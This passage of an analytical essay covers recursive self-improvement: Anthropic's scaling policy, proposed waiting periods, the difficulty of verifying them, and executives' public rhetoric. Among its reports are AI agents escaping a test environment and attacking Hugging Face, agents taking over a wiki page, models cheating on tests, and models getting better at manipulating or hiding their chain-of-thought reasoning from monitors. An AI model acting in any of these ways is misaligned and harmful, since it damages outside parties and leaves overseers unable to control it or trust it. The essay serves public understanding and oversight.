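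The immediate consequences were modest. Anthropic's plan for this level includes ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development work, and regular tests of Claude's behavior. Its policy also requires an outside review whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information a safety researcher would need. Reviewers see the report almost unredacted and publish their comments. But the policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had just said that its newest released model didn't, so it is unclear whether the November determination triggered the review requirement or only meant that the requirement would soon apply.

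The policy requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it has to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic has to match their safeguards and delay until it does. Neither situation is likely when several companies have similarly capable models and there is no agreed standard of safety.

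According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original, stricter policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but reaching a threshold that could once have required a pause now mostly commits Anthropic to do more safety work and publish more about it.

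In a review published in November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The criticism is serious because Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer use these reports to decide whether development should continue. If the August estimate was too low, the company may have been closer to its threshold than they believed. Anthropic updated its position within three months, after giving METR access to internal data.

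### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

Safeguards at one company don't slow the others, so many people who work on AI have asked governments to get involved. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) reports that a series of incidents with rogue AI agents prompted the letter, that Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki signed it, and that both companies endorsed it within hours.

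According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a bill in Congress called the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds directly to the letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. The bill would have NIST, the US standards agency, track how well AI can improve AI. This would help with measurement but wouldn't slow AI development.

By September, Amodei wanted to go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His second essay, on November 30, outlined a law with five parts. Companies would have to:

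- assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally;
- let the government, or testers it licenses, examine their models;
- give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have;
- wait before using a much stronger model to improve future models;
- hold back models whose abilities have outgrown the available safety and security measures.

The fourth part applies most directly to self-improvement. Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. He points out that AI companies have used models for years to write data filters and speed up calculations on their chips, so a law can't simply ban AI from helping with AI research. He wants to prevent "full RSI", his term for models building their successors without human intervention or understanding, and the wait would apply well before that point.

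In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He announced that Anthropic would try a shorter wait by itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh's *AI* (2026) adds that safety and security work is exempt, and that Anthropic has postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These steps go beyond Anthropic's October S-1, which Mowshowitz read as telling investors that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic calls the steps experiments, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that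 the wait could grow longer over time.

### How much a wait would slow progress

Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor is slightly misleading. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each fission causes fewer others, and enough rods will stop the chain reaction. A wait only lengthens each pass through the loop, as the delays in the growth models do.

Even so, a fixed wait can slow growth substantially when the loop is fast. Suppose the extra capability doubles with each pass. If a pass takes six months, adding a two-month wait stretches it to eight, and after two years the extra capability has grown 8-fold instead of 16-fold. If a pass takes one month, the same wait stretches it to three, and after six months the growth is 4-fold instead of 64-fold. A fixed wait therefore slows growth most late in an acceleration, when people would also most need the time.

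Actual delays would be smaller than this suggests, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, or about two days for each day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of roughly six months. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two in his September essay.

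Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gets similar results, though he uses the same group's model, so the agreement is not independent evidence:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

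These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they are based on the assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. In his model, Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

Lifland likes the idea of a waiting period but thinks 14 days is far too short. He believes making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research while the two countries negotiate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14 days more harshly. He argues that if dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

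How much a delay matters also depends on the size of the American lead. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A four-month delay would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down as well. One such delay is manageable, but without an international agreement, it leaves little room for the much longer slowdown that Lifland wants.

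### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic, one of the leaders in the race that the law would slow, helped to write the proposal. A large company can also afford evaluators, audits and idle models more easily than a challenger can.

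Supporters of the plan can point to several features that an industry trying to protect itself would probably have left out. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and strongly agrees with Amodei's argument that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The wait would also most affect whichever company had the strongest new model, often Anthropic itself.

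This is a good answer to the claim that the plan was designed to keep small companies out, but it doesn't show that Anthropic gains nothing. A challenger just below the leaders would still face the costs, and a reputation for caution is valuable. Gizmodo criticized earlier calls for a slowdown for letting the companies look like champions of safety without doing very much. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's essay, according to Parekh, so investors evidently did not expect the plan to hurt the company much. A rule can still benefit both a company and the public, and the charge of capture is weak evidence about whether this one would reduce the risk.

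The political scientist Dave Karpf shares the suspicion, but in his response to the September essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues instead that the AI industry can't be trusted to regulate itself. In a shorter note, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He also rejects the comparison between METR's staff and bank examiners, because banks obey their examiners for fear of government penalties. Unlike Anthropic's voluntary steps, the November plan partly meets this objection by letting the government block releases and internal training.

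### Checking that a company has waited

Even a regulator that could impose real penalties would have to find out whether a company had used its new model too early. This is harder than checking whether the company has released a product, because the forbidden use happens on the company's own computers and can look much like ordinary work.

The first difficulty is deciding when the wait begins. A company saves many versions of a model during training, and one saved a week before training ends may be nearly as good as the final one. If the wait begins only when training ends, researchers could use the earlier version in the meantime. A company could also improve its model in many small steps, none of which produces a model that counts as "much stronger" than the last.

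The exemption for safety work could also lead to more capable models. Suppose the new model is allowed to study why an older one sometimes cheats on tests, and it discovers a flaw in the training data. Fixing the flaw makes the next model both more honest and more capable. The company would not have broken the rule on purpose, and its researchers can't forget what they learned. But if the law banned safety work too, the company couldn't use its best tool for the work that the wait is supposed to allow time for.

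Evaluators inside the company could catch obvious violations. Anthropic's plan to log all important AI development would help, since the logs could show which model wrote a piece of training code and when. But they would depend on the company for complete logs, and the company might be running thousands of agents. Evaluators would also have to judge the purpose of a task, which an agent's instructions may not reveal.

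Competitors need assurance too, since a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has less reason to wait. In September, a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all leading laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development that third parties could verify. Anthropic has also asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" across the industry. Neither explains how verification would work, and it would be harder still in China, where American evaluators cannot access the laboratories.

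Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies can use for AI research. Chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count them, but they would still have to distinguish chips that run experiments from chips that serve customers. A cap would also limit research done with the previous model, which the waiting period does not restrict.

A simpler problem is that the 14-day wait is shorter than the 30 days Anthropic's own policy gives outside reviewers to comment on a risk report. If the wait and a review began on the same day, the wait would end before the review was due.

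## How companies speak of self-improvement in public

Since 2025, the executives of AI companies have talked less about AGI in public and more about RSI.

### From AGI to RSI

In January 2025, Sam Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He preferred OpenAI's five-level scale, because each level would count as AGI to some people and a scale at least gave an idea of progress. He later said that a new OpenAI model had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of reasoning puzzles, where 85% counted as a pass. PYMNTS wrote in its headline that the model "Passes AGI Threshold", an example of the loose usage Altman had described.

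In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote on his blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) explains that "takeoff" refers to the moment AI begins to improve itself. As evidence, Altman cited scientists who said that AI had made them two or three times as productive. He acknowledged that this was different from an AI system rewriting its own code autonomously, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

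The word "larval" implies that using AI tools is an early stage of a process that will end in AI research without people. That was Altman's prediction, not something he had observed. The productivity reports were also weak evidence, since the developers in METR's trial that year thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

Sam Altman may once have ruled out recursive self-improvement, but the forum discussion *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement* is a second-hand report of what he said. One commenter thought the unspoken distinction was whether a person has to step in before each new round of improvement.

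In May 2026, TechCrunch called recursive self-improvement (RSI) the new AGI, and just as hard to define. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in a podcast interview that RSI was "a continuum" on which everyone was making progress, but that "we aren't quite there yet" in the sense most people mean. The term spread much more widely in June, after Anthropic published figures on how much code Claude writes. DeepLearning.AI reports that other companies took advantage of the attention, and that OpenAI wrote of seeing "early signs" of RSI in its own systems. By September, Willison (2026) thought RSI had become OpenAI's "new AGI", and noticed that one of the company's posts didn't spell out the abbreviation.

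The new term at least names a particular activity, as Toner recommends. But if RSI is a continuum, a company can report early signs of it for years without being wrong. RSI is also harder for outsiders to check than general ability, because anyone with a subscription can test whether a model is good at accounting, but only the company's staff can see whether it is speeding up their research.

### Two publications on one day

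On September 6, 2026, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, alongside the progress report in which it said it had built a research intern. Based on internal results, Pachocki has "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement. He expects the systems of the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones, and to drive more and more of their own development. He gives no date and doesn't describe the results, so readers can't judge how well they support his expectation.

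Most of the essay is about why this worries him. OpenAI's main method for checking whether a model is behaving as intended is to monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki writes that the method is becoming less reliable for three reasons:

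- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Together, the two publications describe a company that is giving more of its research to its agents while becoming less able to follow their reasoning.

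Pachocki also writes that OpenAI focuses its research on RSI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI has put off making its models better at mathematical research because RSI and automated alignment research seem more urgent. Yet he doesn't think that greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the field as a whole. These positions are compatible, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind even if everyone would be better off slowing down together. But this also makes the warning weak evidence that OpenAI will slow down by itself.

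Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defense against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument isn't strictly circular if somebody else would build the dangerous systems anyway. Even then, it mainly supports using the best available models to protect computers and infrastructure, and it's not obvious that this requires automating AI research as fast as possible. Pachocki agrees that defense must not become an excuse for recklessness. He wants mandatory safety standards for continued development but doesn't propose where to set them.

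### Musk on people leaving the loop

Elon Musk has made a similar prediction with much more confidence. At a conference in March 2026, he said that "every successive model is built by the one before it", according to TeamDay's *Elon Musk*. He said the process was not yet fully automated, but he thought it might be by the end of the year, and by 2027 at the latest. When the host asked whether a hard takeoff (a sudden, very fast rise in AI capability) would follow, Musk replied that it was already happening. As evidence, he said he would go to sleep after one massive breakthrough and wake up to another. He also admitted that his company's Grok models were behind at coding, one of the main skills a model needs to build its successor.

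By the summer, Altman was talking the same way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes both men as saying we are now in "the singularity", a term for the point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human control or understanding. Axios pointed out that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and that people still chose the research goals.

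Pachocki and Musk both expect AI to take over more of its own development. For Pachocki, the main challenge is to keep people part of the process, whereas Musk describes their departure mostly as a matter of timing. (Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, rejects the goal of unlimited autonomy. The News International's *How close is AI to recursive self-improvement?* (2026) quotes his preference for AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits".)

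In August, Musk reportedly told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it would matter who came first if nobody could control the result. Musk could have argued that the first builder might shape an AI's values before losing control of it, but Landymore found no such argument in the reports.

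Musk has also long warned that humanity might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. In October he instead described this as a possible success, though he still expressed concern about safety, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

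Musk's most useful statement on the subject is his deadline for fully automating the process, because it can be tested. If people at his company are still choosing experiments in January 2028, the company will have missed the deadline.

### A warning, a promise and a claim to lead

In June, Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". A government official would probably read this as a warning. An investor might read it as a sign that Anthropic will soon have something its competitors lack, and a researcher looking for a job might conclude that Anthropic is the best place to work. Anthropic may have intended only the warning, but it benefits from all three readings.

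Anthropic promised investors a growing supply of compute multipliers, and GV wrote of its investment in Recursive Superintelligence that "the self-improvement loop can be closed". Even a call for caution can be good for business. *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?*, a magazine article from June, suggests that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up. The article nonetheless says that Anthropic's leaders "seem sincere". It also reports that Jack Clark put the chance of AI being able to create its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. Giving a probability commits him to more than saying that AI "could" do this, although a single forecast of 60% can't be very wrong whatever happens.

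*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that METR's report on Anthropic came out about two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic had also redacted the most useful evidence. These facts are a good reason to want the redacted material, but they don't show that METR's estimate is wrong.

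### The charge of hype

Some readers of Altman's June 2025 post accused him of "shameless hype". DeepLearning.AI reports similar complaints about Anthropic's June article. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, described the article more generously as some navel-gazing, "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". The sincerity is plausible, since Anthropic's staff said in a survey that they expect far more from AI by 2030 than the public does. They could still be wrong, especially since they have a financial interest in being right.

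The usual reply is that companies also publish evidence that is damaging or unwelcome to them. Admissions of weakness are more convincing examples than warnings of danger, because a company that calls its model dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful. In a survey that Anthropic published with its Mythos preview, only five of 18 engineers thought the model could soon replace a mid-level engineer, even with better software around it. According to TechCrunch, the engineers listed weaknesses in managing a vague, week-long task, checking its own work and following instructions. A company that only wanted to create excitement about RSI would have left this out. Pachocki also admitted that OpenAI's main monitoring method is getting less reliable, which does not help sell GPT-6 Astra.

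OpenAI says it stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked another company, Hugging Face. In August it restricted Astra further, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

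The August restrictions therefore set Astra back but hardly reduced OpenAI's training overall. Companies do release unwelcome evidence, but selectively. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing numbers that make its own restraint look smaller, but Kahn reports that evidence emerged in the days before the two publications that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

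The charge fits Musk's "hard takeoff" best, since he offered no measurement. Altman's "the takeoff has started" went well beyond his evidence, even though he qualified it in the same post. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, but Altman didn't have that finding in June 2025. Pachocki's expectation is harder to classify because the evidence is private, but he combined it with a call for slower development, which could cost OpenAI money if governments act on it.

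Journalists add some of the exaggeration. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday measures running time, but Kahn described it as more than three days of research output. The News International reported as fact that OpenAI's models had left notes for their successors, while Der Spiegel (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the models involved had written the alleged notes. Even if the notes were real, they would count as self-improvement only if they helped a later model become more capable.

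### Aguirre's objection to the goal itself

Anthony Aguirre thinks AI companies are getting closer to full autonomy and shouldn't be trying to reach it. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), he points to Anthropic's charts of how much research AI does and calls the pursuit "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". The fear is that research at AI's speed would produce a superintelligence nobody can control.

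Aguirre objects to taking people out of the process at all, which goes further than most proposals to slow development. Better monitoring and a few years' delay might satisfy Pachocki, but they wouldn't resolve this objection. The objection does leave room for AI that helps human researchers, which Weston and Foerster propose.

The companies' main replies are that automated research could bring advances in medicine and science, and that a competitor will do it if they don't. The first is a reason to want better AI, but it doesn't show that the research has to be fully autonomous. The second is stronger, but it is an argument for an international agreement. Aguirre can't show that people would lose control, and in writing "worst idea in history" he assumes that they probably would. But a mistake of this kind might be impossible to reverse, and OpenAI itself admits that it doesn't know how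 to reach full RSI safely. OpenAI says that whether to proceed at all should depend on "informed democratic choices", but by Pachocki's account it is already directing its research toward RSI before anyone has made those choices.

### What a reader needs to know

In July 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 57.9% on its "RSI Index", up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The index covers work such as fixing research systems and running machine learning experiments. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the subject, points out that OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks, their weights or the formula. The score is therefore not a pass rate, and it doesn't mean that AI is 58% of the way to RSI. To judge a claim like this, a reader needs five facts:

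- What improved. It could be a model, the software around it, the staff's output or the ability to make further improvements. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the research, also asks whether a system has kept its earlier abilities.
- By how much. The time or cost of reaching a given result is more informative than lines of code or points on a private index.
- Against which baseline. Anthropic compares its eightfold rise in code per engineer with 2021–2025, METR's analysis used 2021–2024, and DeepLearning.AI gives the first quarter of 2023. It also matters whether compute grew over the same period.
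- With what human work. People may have chosen the problem, corrected the agents or thrown out the failures.
- Who checked, and what they were free to publish.
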